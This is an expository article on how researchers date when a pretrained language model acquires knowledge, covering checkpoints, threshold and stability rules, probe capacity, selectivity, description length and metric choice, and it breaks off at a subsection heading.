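# When has a pretrained model learned something? Thresholds, stability and reference models as criteria

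## What does it mean to date a piece of knowledge in training?

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. The model starts with random weights (the numbers that determine its output) and learns to predict hidden or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a very large body of text. After each batch of text, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Each adjustment is called a training step, or update. A finished model can usually inflect a verb and name the capital of France. It could do neither at step 0, so it learned both during training, and a small number of studies have examined when this happens.

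Researchers date a piece of knowledge using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at known points in training. The checkpoint from step 3,000 is the model as it stood after 3,000 updates, and researchers can load and test it like any finished model.

Researchers test what a model has learned with probes. A structural probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce its output. To probe for parts of speech, a researcher feeds in sentences, collects the activations for each word, and trains the classifier to label the word as a noun, a verb and so on. If the classifier then labels new sentences well, the activations hold that information in an easily extracted form. A behavioural probe uses the model's own predictions instead of an added classifier. For example, it can test whether the model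 assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

A score has to be compared with its chance level, the score expected from guessing. Chance is 50% for a choice between two sentences, 25% for a choice among four, and close to zero when the model has to pick one word from its whole vocabulary. So 50% accuracy is no better than guessing when there are two options, but it is impressive when the model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

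Plotting each checkpoint's score against the training step gives a learning curve, which typically lies flat at chance, climbs, and levels off. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found, for example, that their models start to learn gender agreement ("Mary saw herself", not "himself") between about step 100 and step 1,000. One curve may not be enough, because a date read from it strictly applies only to that run. A run's seed is the number that fixes its random initial weights, its data order, or both, and a new seed produces a somewhat different model. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, giving ten curves per size with the existing runs. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss.

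### From a curve to a date

Suppose a run has checkpoints at steps $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$ and a probe gives them the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The acquisition time is the first step at which this curve meets a stated condition. In the plainest version, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call emergence time, the score only has to exceed a threshold. A slightly more general form covers most of the rules in use:

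$$T = \min\{\, t_i : s_i \ge \theta,\ s_{i+1} \ge \theta,\ \dots,\ s_{i+k-1} \ge \theta \,\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the pass mark and $k$ is the number of consecutive checkpoints at which the score must meet it. With $k = 1$, the acquisition time is the first checkpoint at which the score meets $\theta$. The inequalities are reversed for measures on which lower is better, such as surprisal (the negative log probability that the model gives to the correct token). If no checkpoint qualifies, the run has no acquisition time for that item, and the researcher must decide how to handle the missing value.

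$T$ is only as precise as the spacing of the checkpoints. If the score fails at step 20,000 and passes at the next checkpoint, step 40,000, it crossed the threshold somewhere between the two, but the formula gives 40,000.

To apply the formula, the researcher chooses what $s$ measures, how high $\theta$ is, what $\theta$ is compared with, and how long the score has to hold.

Dating a piece of knowledge starts with choosing what to measure, because different measures give different curves over training. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small models on tasks such as sorting and multiplication and recorded both accuracy and the log probability of the right answer. The log probability crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. At that midpoint, the models typically answered at most 15% of the questions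 correctly.

The pass mark has to be above chance, because a model can score at chance without having learned anything. Beyond that, researchers have a lot of freedom in where to set it. Billa uses 50% accuracy, because the model then gets the task right more often than not, and calls the definition "simply a practical choice". That seems the right attitude, since a researcher who wants to know when a model becomes dependable at a task has good reason to set the mark much higher.

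The mark also needs a standard of comparison. A fixed threshold is the same number for every model. A relative threshold is a share of the best score the same model reaches during its run, $\theta = \alpha \max_j s_j$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.95, for example. A weak model can meet a relative threshold while still performing badly in absolute terms. The standard can also be a reference model, either a separate model or a designated checkpoint, whose score or activations the curve has to approach.

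The last question is how long a crossing must last. Scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, so a single high score that occurs by chance can count as a first crossing. A sustained crossing guards against this by requiring several consecutive passes (Billa requires three). The strictest version requires the score to stay at or above the threshold until the run ends.

The date assigned to a piece of knowledge can depend heavily on the criterion used. Suppose a model is given a two-choice test at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000, and its accuracies are 50, 53, 66, 76, 71, 79, 84 and 86%, respectively.

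| Rule | Pass mark on this curve | Acquisition time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 60% | 60% | step 4,000 |
| Fixed threshold of 75% | 75% | step 8,000 |
| Fixed threshold of 75%, held for three checkpoints | 75% | step 32,000 |
| 95% of the model's own best score | 81.7% | step 64,000 |
| Within 2 points of a reference model that scores 87% | 85% | step 128,000 |

The five dates differ by up to a factor of 32, even though the model and the test are the same. All five are valid because each rule defines "learned" differently, so a sentence like "the model learned agreement at step 8,000" is incomplete unless it states the rule.

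### An early systematic study

Researchers were probing partly trained models before anyone had settled on such rules. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) followed ALBERT, a compact model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, through a million steps of pretraining. They found that its knowledge of the world fluctuated and did not generally improve with more training. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) then studied systematically when in pretraining a model acquires each of several kinds of knowledge.

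They studied the base version of RoBERTa, another blank-filling model, which has 125 million parameters. The method requires intermediate copies of the model, or checkpoints, so they repeated the pretraining themselves. They ran 1 million updates with 256 text sequences in each, where the recipe they were following had 125,000 updates with 2,048. The total number of sequences is the same, but the smaller updates let them track training in finer detail. The run made just under three passes over 205 GB of text and took around 15 days on eight processor cores built for machine learning. They saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps, and more often during the first 12,800, for about 62 in all. They also reshuffled the data before every pass to spread the text relevant to any one probe evenly over the run. Otherwise, a date could simply reflect when the encyclopedia articles appeared in the data.

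Each checkpoint went through five existing packages of probes:

| Package | Knowledge | Kind of probe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | Linguistic | Structural | Label each word of a sentence with its part of speech |
| BLiMP | Linguistic | Behavioural | Prefer "Aaron broke the unicycle" to "Aaron broken the unicycle" |
| LAMA | Factual and commonsense | Behavioural | "You can use ___ to bathe your dog" (shampoo) |
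| CAT | Commonsense | Behavioural | Prefer "Money can be used for buying cars" to the same sentence with "stars" |
| oLMpics | Reasoning | Behavioural | "A chicken ___ has horns": never, rarely, sometimes, often or always |

The packages differ in how strictly they give credit. For BLiMP and CAT, Liu and colleagues blanked out the words of each sentence one at a time, averaged the log probabilities of the missing words, and gave credit if the good sentence scored higher than its rivals. LAMA gives credit only if the right word scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary, while oLMpics offers two to five candidates. Liu and colleagues dated learning with a relative threshold, counting the updates needed to reach 90, 95 or 97% of the model's own best score, and compared the curves with baselines such as random guessing.

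In this 2021 study, linguistic knowledge developed quickly and stably, while knowledge of facts and common sense developed more slowly and with more fluctuation. Most of the reasoning abilities did not develop.

The last result comes from a small model of its time. In 2026, Liu, Sun and colleagues saw simple logic and multistep arithmetic emerge during the pretraining of larger models, on tests they designed. The broad ordering held when Liu and colleagues pretrained the same architecture on five other corpora, which varied in subject and in size from 4 to 36 GB, though the speed and the final scores changed. All six runs used the same recipe and model size, however, so they provide little evidence about whether the order would hold for a different kind of model.

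The two early studies also disagree about whether factual knowledge grows with training. Liu and colleagues found that it does. They attributed the difference to the choice of probes, since Chiang and colleagues had used only part of one fact collection, T-REx, on which scores level off early, while scores on other LAMA tests were still rising.

### Dating skills in models that someone else trained

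In 2021, anyone who wanted a learning curve more or less had to pay for a training run. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the model families then available and counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Their own suite has 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints saved at step 0, at ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. All the models were trained on their data in the same order, and the release includes tools for reconstructing exactly which text a model had been trained on before any given checkpoint.

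The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since done the same for larger models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) released models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters with thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the intermediate checkpoints and data from every stage of its pipeline, which includes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Loading a checkpoint takes one line of code, and the model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* shows how to load the model as it was at step 10,000 by adding that step's name to the usual command.

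Dating a skill now requires only running the tests, and most recent researchers date skills in models they did not train. They can therefore use only the checkpoints that the model's developers released. From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart, so a skill learned in that period cannot be dated more precisely. The problem is worst for early learning. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms at or before roughly 100 million tokens. They could not date this change in OLMo 3, which has no public checkpoints from that early phase. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* partly solves the problem for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It is a rerun from the official starting weights that supplies additional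 early checkpoints, though Ai2 warns that performance may differ slightly from the original run.

The public suites usually include only one training run per configuration. *PolyPythias* provides repeat runs, but only for models up to 410 million parameters. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) argues that without repeat runs, it is impossible to predict when a particular seed will acquire a skill.

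### What the dates are for

Researchers most often date knowledge to find the order in which a model learns things. If grammar reliably precedes facts, or the parts of a skill precede the whole, that is evidence about how learning builds on itself. But an order is only as reliable as the match between the criteria used to date each item. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models acquire morphology, the inflection of words, before meaning. In Pythia, the morphology curve flattens between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and the meaning curve only after 100 billion. But the morphology curve tracks the probability of correct word forms, while the meaning curve tracks how closely a word's embedding (the vector that represents it) resembles its final state. A model might use a word well while its embedding is still changing. The conclusion may be right, but comparing two different kinds of date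 isn't enough to establish it.

Knowing when a model learns something also helps in deciding how long to train it. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT checkpoints on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and got an average score of 80.23 from the checkpoint at 250,000 steps. The remaining 750,000 steps raised it to no more than 81.50. In 2021, Liu and colleagues listed more efficient pretraining as one of their aims. How early training can stop depends on what the model is for, because models learn facts more slowly than grammar and would still be learning them when scores on the grammar probes level off.

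An experiment can use acquisition time as its outcome. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, randomly assigned otherwise identical facts in a synthetic language to shallower or deeper statistical evidence and found that deeper evidence delayed early acquisition more than fourfold.

Dating skills can also help engineers monitor training. A large pretraining run can cost millions of dollars, and engineers follow it mainly through its average loss, which falls smoothly even while particular skills appear abruptly. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest using a set of dated skills as a timetable to judge whether a new run is ahead or behind. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* looks for early signs that a skill will appear. In OLMo 2, an internal precursor of the ability to copy earlier text was already in place at 1 billion tokens,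 when the ability itself was absent. The ability passed its threshold only at the 21-billion-token checkpoint.

Monitoring restricts the choice of rule more than the other uses do. A fixed threshold can be applied while the run is still going. A sustained crossing over three checkpoints can only be confirmed two checkpoints late, and a share of the model's own best score can't be calculated until the run is over and the best score is known. Small models are also difficult to monitor. Ettinger and colleagues used them to guide the development of OLMo 3 and found that on some tasks such models score at chance, and the differences between them are hard to tell from benchmark noise.

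## Does the choice of probe and score change the date?

Suppose a researcher reports that a model had learned to tell nouns from verbs by step 20,000. This could mean that, by then, a classifier could decode each word's part of speech from the model's activations, that the model used this information when making predictions, or that it gave correct answers on a test that requires the information.

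Information can become decodable from a model's activations, start to affect its predictions, and lead to correct answers at different times. A model can't use information that its activations don't contain, but they may contain it long before any prediction depends on it. A model that uses the information may still get most answers wrong, because a full answer usually takes other skills as well. Structural probes show when the information becomes decodable, and behavioural probes show when the model answers correctly, but finding out when the model starts using the information requires an experiment on the activations themselves.

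Liu and colleagues (2021) tested grammar with both kinds of probe and got different dates. The structural probes reached the 97% mark after 20% of pretraining (step 200,000), and the behavioural probes in BLiMP reached it after 36% (step 360,000). The two sets of probes also test different parts of grammar, so the type of probe may not explain the whole gap.

### How a powerful probe dates knowledge too early

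Researchers train a structural probe on labelled words, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, so it can learn the labels from those examples instead of finding them in the activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to tag "walk" as a verb because "walk" usually had that tag in its training data. This probe needs only the word's identity from the activations. Even an untrained network supplies that, because random weights scramble the input without necessarily losing it.

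How far a probe can exploit this depends on its capacity, which is roughly how complicated a rule it can learn. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers and can learn much more complicated rules. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues tried MLP probes on RoBERTa and found that they scored much higher than linear probes even on the randomly initialised model, in some cases almost as high as at any point in pretraining. When scores start that high, there is almost no improvement to put a date on, so they used linear probes in the study itself.

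*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) compared ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers, with a version that had random matrices in place of everything above the embedding layer. An MLP probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on the trained model and 95.7% on the randomised one. If these were the last and first checkpoints of a run, a threshold of 97% of the best score would set the pass mark at 94.9%, and the model would count as having learned parts of speech at step 0. The same would happen on two of the paper's other six tasks, recognising named entities and working out which expressions refer to the same thing. The randomised model had a slight advantage over a real first checkpoint because it kept its trained embeddings.

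A weak probe can instead make the date too late. If the model stores a property in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover, a linear probe will miss it, possibly until long after the model has started using it. So using the weakest available probe doesn't guarantee a reliable date.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They start from a real task, such as assigning one of 45 part-of-speech tags to every word. For each distinct word $v$ in the vocabulary they draw a random tag $C(v)$, and they give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context:

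$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_n))$$

If "walk" happens to draw "determiner", it is a determiner in every sentence. The probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A large gap is evidence that the probe didn't get its high score on the real task by memorising. Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo show how little accuracy alone reveals about this:

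| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining a probe at the time, but it did not consistently help.

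Their comparison of ELMo's two layers matters more for dating when a model learned something. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from word identity being easier to read there. Checkpoints can differ in the same way, so part of a rise in accuracy during training may only show that words are becoming easier to identify. To rule this out, a researcher would have to run the control task at every checkpoint. Choosing a selective kind of probe in advance, as Chiang and colleagues did when they settled on linear classifiers for ALBERT, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

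Selectivity is still a standard remedy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. But it rests on the assumption that random tags are unrelated to the activations, so that the control score reflects the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's experiments suggested the opposite. If the control score depended only on the probe, it would be the same for every set of activations. But in Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign, but it depends on the model as well as the probe.

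### Description length

Voita and Titov instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. They imagine that Alice has a model's activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them already have a probe that gives label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, the cost is

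$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of one half, and almost no bits if that probability was close to one. The recipient doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too. The total is the description length of the labels, and shorter is better.

One way to include the probe is the variational code, which charges for its weights directly:

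$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[L_p]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. The second term is $L_p$ from above, averaged over probes with weights drawn from $\beta$. A probe that needs many precisely set weights has a large KL term.

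The online code avoids sending the probe at all. Alice sends a small first block of $t_1$ labels with no help from a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each when there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end of the data:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} L_j$$

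Here $S$ is the number of blocks, and $L_j$ is the code length of block $j$ under the probe trained on all earlier blocks.

If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it from the first few blocks, and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. Memorising takes many bits, because the probe can't predict a word's random tag until it has been trained on that word.

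On ELMo's embedding layer, an MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the embeddings encode random tags better than grammar. Description length, measured with the online code, gave the sensible ranking, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten versions of the probe, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length never did.

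Description length also separates trained models from random ones more clearly. On parts of speech, the randomised ELMo was only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its online code was 53% longer (294 kilobits against 192). On labelling phrases, its code was almost twice as long as the trained model's. Learning would therefore be easier to date from a curve of description length than from one of MLP accuracy, which has hardly any room to rise. *Subspace Chronicles*, a later study, tracks description length over training.

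Description length should also be less sensitive to the probe's random seed. ELMo's first layer scored 0.17 points higher in accuracy than its second with one seed, and 0.10 points lower with another. Once a curve has flattened, differences that small can change which checkpoint first reaches 97% of the best score. Description length ranked the layers the same way with all five seeds.

However, the method doesn't supply a threshold for learning, because the number of bits depends on the size of the dataset and has no obvious equivalent of 50% accuracy. The untrained checkpoint seems a better baseline than blind guessing, since the random layers of ELMo already gave a much shorter code than the embeddings alone.

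### Is the information there from the start?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be weak. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the labels $Y$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the labels, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. No probe $q$ can get its average loss $H_q(Y \mid R)$ below that remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound:

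$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

A weak probe underestimates the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a closer lower bound. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because the two are the same in terms of information.

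They then argue that the activations of BERT, a well-known blank-filling model, contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence does. A model computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed procedure, which can't add information about the labels. It doesn't lose any either if every word in every context gets its own distinct activation vector, which is a mild assumption.

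This argument also applies to an untrained model. A random network that gives distinct vectors to distinct inputs contains the same information as the finished model, so mutual information stays constant throughout training and, by that measure, every piece of linguistic knowledge dates from step 0.

Liu and colleagues replied in 2021 that this view ignores how the information is structured. By "knowledge" they mean information that is easy to extract, and they point out that MLP probes can't explain why later checkpoints do better on downstream tasks after fine-tuning. Their reply seems decisive for dating, since a quantity that can't change during training can't show when something was learned. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that ease of extraction needs a more formal definition. Description length is a good candidate, because it includes the complexity of the probe and can fall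 while mutual information stays constant. If learning is defined by ease of extraction, every date is relative to a kind of probe, so "encoded by step 20,000" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe, as "linearly decodable by step 20,000" does.

Pimentel and colleagues also offer a practical warning about tasks. They compared the information in BERT's activations with the information in the word alone, stripped of its context:

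$$\text{gain} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R))$$

where $c$ is a function that removes the context. For parts of speech, their estimates for BERT beat the control in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Most words are nearly unambiguous in their part of speech, so a part-of-speech curve may largely trace how easy it is to read off the identity of a word. Tasks that depend on context give more informative dates.

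### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can be selective, and the description length short, even when the information has no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. One way is to erase the information from the activations, leaving the rest as intact as possible, and check whether the predictions get worse. Another is patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Repeating such a test at every checkpoint would show when the model first uses the information. That date could be well after the linear probe's date, or before it if the model uses the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

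Probes combined with interventions still need controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether patching a particular activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed in two fully trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a successful activation above an unsuccessful one. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Hewitt and Liang's random tags would not have ruled out the position shortcut, because they were designed to rule out a different one.

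### Answers that a probe finds before the model gives them

In a preprint, Billa compared decodable information with correct answers over the course of training. The six transformers had between 405,000 and 151 million parameters, and each learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, for a total of 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, when most of the learning happened, and less often after that.

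The models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations under Billa's rule, which requires 50% accuracy held for three checkpoints. The dates ranged from step 100, for comparing numbers in the largest model, to step 56,000, for the hardest multiplication in a model with 7.4 million parameters.

For five of the six models, Billa also trained linear probes on the final layer's activations to predict the correct next token of the answer. At the last checkpoint before the model acquired a task, the probe could already predict most of the tokens. The table gives the results for the smallest model at medium difficulty. The last column estimates how often the probe would get a whole answer right, assuming for simplicity that its errors on different tokens are independent.

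| Task | Model: whole answers correct | Probe: tokens correct | Probe: implied whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse five digits | 2% | 83% | about 39% |
| Sort five numbers | 34% | 98% | about 90% |
| Add two 2-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | 42–56% |
| Multiply 1-digit by 2-digit | 44% | 76% | 44–58% |

The conversion matters because Billa scored the model on whole answers and the probe on single tokens, as the preprint acknowledges. For reversing and sorting, the gap remains after the conversion, so the information was present in the model even though the model wasn't producing the answer. For addition and multiplication, the difference in scoring could account for most of the probe's apparent head start.

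The evidence from parity is weaker still. The models spell out "ODD" or "EVEN" letter by letter, so only the first letter is uncertain. If the probe's score covers every letter, as the description of the method suggests, a probe that guessed the first letter at random and got the rest right would score about 86%. The reported parity scores are between 87 and 94%. Billa ran no control task and attributes some high scores at initialisation, such as those for comparing numbers, to the probe's capacity. On this evidence, information can be decodable before a model answers correctly, but how long before remains unclear for most of the tasks.

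The preprint's main claim is about another early sign, the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy. This number collapsed within roughly the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On hard tasks the collapse always came before acquisition, but it comes so early on every task that it would precede almost any skill that takes thousands of steps to learn.

Billa found the same pattern in Pythia 2.8B on a logical deduction task and put the gap at roughly 49,000 steps. The recovery came by step 1,000, which would put acquisition at about step 50,000, when accuracy was 24%. Accuracy reached 50%, the mark Billa used for the small models, only at step 143,000. Using that mark would make the gap nearly three times as long.

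### Accuracy and log probability

The choice of score can change the date at which a model appears to have learned something, even when the model and questions stay the same. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that abilities that seem to appear suddenly can be artefacts of the metric. In Billa's summary of the argument, accuracy can jump sharply while log probability improves gradually.

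If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets a five-token answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who plots whole answers therefore sees a late take-off, even though accuracy on single tokens climbs steadily.

The two metrics also give different dates in Billa's small models. Log probability must pass the halfway point between its initial and final values and stay above it for three checkpoints. The models met this criterion 3 to 15 times sooner than they reached 50% accuracy.

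The halfway point in log probability is easy to reach. The models choose among 41 characters, so an untrained one gives the correct character a probability of about 1/41, or a log probability of about −3.7. If a fully trained model ends up near 0, the halfway point is about −1.9, a probability of only 16%. A model that has learned only that the next character is a digit would already have covered 38% of the distance to 0. Some of the early progress in log probability can come from learning the format of the answer.

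Billa also reports how accurate the models were at other points along the same scale:

| Share of the rise in log probability | Typical accuracy at that point |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0–10% |
| 50% | 0–15% |
| 75% | 30–65% |
| 90% | 50–90% |

Much of the disagreement between the two metrics therefore comes from where Billa put the mark on the log-probability scale. At 90% of the rise, the two would give fairly similar dates. The choice of mark also affects the preprint's main claim. In the 85-million-parameter model, the collapse in dimensions preceded acquisition in 22% of the hard cases when Billa dated acquisition by the halfway mark, and in all of them at the 90% mark. Varying the accuracy mark between 30% and 70% made no such difference for the hard tasks.

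Billa concludes that accuracy is the better basis for dating, because a model at the halfway point can't yet do the task. That is right if the question is when a model becomes able to do something. Log probability is better for finding when learning starts, because it shows progress while accuracy is still at zero. As Billa summarizes it, Schaeffer and colleagues' point is about the shape of the curve and doesn't imply that the earlier date is the true one.

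### The choice of questions

The dispute over factual knowledge between Chiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues depends on the choice of questions, and it is narrower than it first appears. Chiang and colleagues deny any general improvement in their abstract, but in their list of findings they write that ALBERT does "generally gain more world knowledge" while apparently renewing what it knows. Every 50,000 steps, they asked ALBERT to complete sentences for seven kinds of fact, such as which company makes a product or which country a city is the capital of. Scores for some kinds of fact stayed level while others swung widely, and the final checkpoint did not always have the best score, so both descriptions could seem fair.

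All seven came from T-REx, the collection on which RoBERTa's score also levelled off early. The scores on factual questions from SQuAD and commonsense questions from ConceptNet kept rising. On another collection, Google-RE, RoBERTa made little progress. If Liu and colleagues had tested only T-REx, they might well have reported that factual knowledge comes early and then stops growing. Their explanation of the dispute is plausible, but the two teams also used different models and training data, so the choice of questions may not fully explain it. A date for "factual knowledge" applies to a particular collection of facts, and an average over several collections can hide large differences between them.

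The form of the task can also change the date. Chiang and colleagues tested whether ALBERT could reproduce a word it had just read and whether it could predict the same kind of word from its context. Both abilities developed in a similar order across parts of speech, with function words such as determiners and prepositions before nouns, but prediction developed much more slowly.

### The way of asking

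With larger models, researchers must also choose a protocol for posing the question. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, or ask it to write an answer, with or without solved examples in the prompt. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes the pretraining of a model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, both the scores and the ranking of these protocols changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, so a protocol that suits an early checkpoint may understate what a later checkpoint can do.

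Their solution is to test each checkpoint under every available protocol and keep the best score. This makes sense for their stated purpose, which is to measure what the model can demonstrate rather than how well it adapts to a format. It also has a predictable effect on dates. If $T_p$ is the step at which the score under protocol $p$ first reaches a fixed threshold, then the best score first reaches that threshold at

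$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_p T_p$$

The combined curve gives the earliest date that any of the protocols would give. Adding protocols can move that date earlier but never later, and each one makes it more likely that a lucky score crosses the threshold. The protocols can also differ in their chance levels, so the best score of a checkpoint that has learned nothing may be the highest of those levels.

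SII and Xinxu AI also used fine-tuning as a stronger test of what a checkpoint can do. They fine-tuned copies of selected checkpoints on the same small set of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following examples, then tested the copies. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average score without fine-tuning stayed near 61, which looks like saturation, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Among the 13 checkpoints they compared in this phase, the one from step 159,000 scored best before fine-tuning, and the one from step 210,000 scored best after it. These differences are small, SII and Xinxu AI didn't repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds, and they used different benchmarks before and after.

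Fine-tuning also has the same problem as a powerful probe. It changes the model's weights using a training set of more than 6 billion tokens, so a good score afterwards may reflect what the model had already learned by that checkpoint or what it learned quickly during fine-tuning. Using the same recipe on every checkpoint makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

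## Where should a fixed pass mark be set?

After choosing a test and a score, a researcher who uses a fixed threshold still has to set its value. Published thresholds range from barely above chance to 90%, and each supports a different claim about the model.

The lowest useful mark is a score that guessing would rarely produce, which depends partly on the number of questions. A model that passes has learned something that helps with the test, but possibly very little. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems on which guessing almost never succeeds. Three checkpoints of its 3-billion-parameter model technically counted as past the point of emergence, although they solved fewer than 3% of the problems. Snell and colleagues write that the same checkpoints would have counted as before that point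 if there had been no larger models for comparison.

Billa's mark of 50% supports the claim that the model is right more often than not. That means much more when the model has to produce the answer than when it chooses between two options. Marks of 80 or 90% support the claim that the model has nearly mastered the task and that a user could mostly rely on it.

High marks have a practical drawback, which is easiest to see on a smooth curve. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) dates skills by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the scores and calculating where it crosses the mark. If the curve rises from a floor $L$ to a ceiling $U$ at rate $r$, with its midpoint at $m$, it crosses the mark $\theta$ at

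$$x_\theta = m + \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{\theta - L}{U - \theta}$$

where $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training tokens. As the mark approaches the ceiling, $U - \theta$ shrinks towards zero and the date moves rapidly later. Take a curve with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 95% and $r = 5$. Raising the mark from 50 to 60% makes the date 22% later, while raising it from 80 to 90% makes it 75% later. The date is least sensitive to the mark halfway between floor and ceiling, which is a good reason to choose a middling mark when nothing else decides the matter.

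### Marks on log probability

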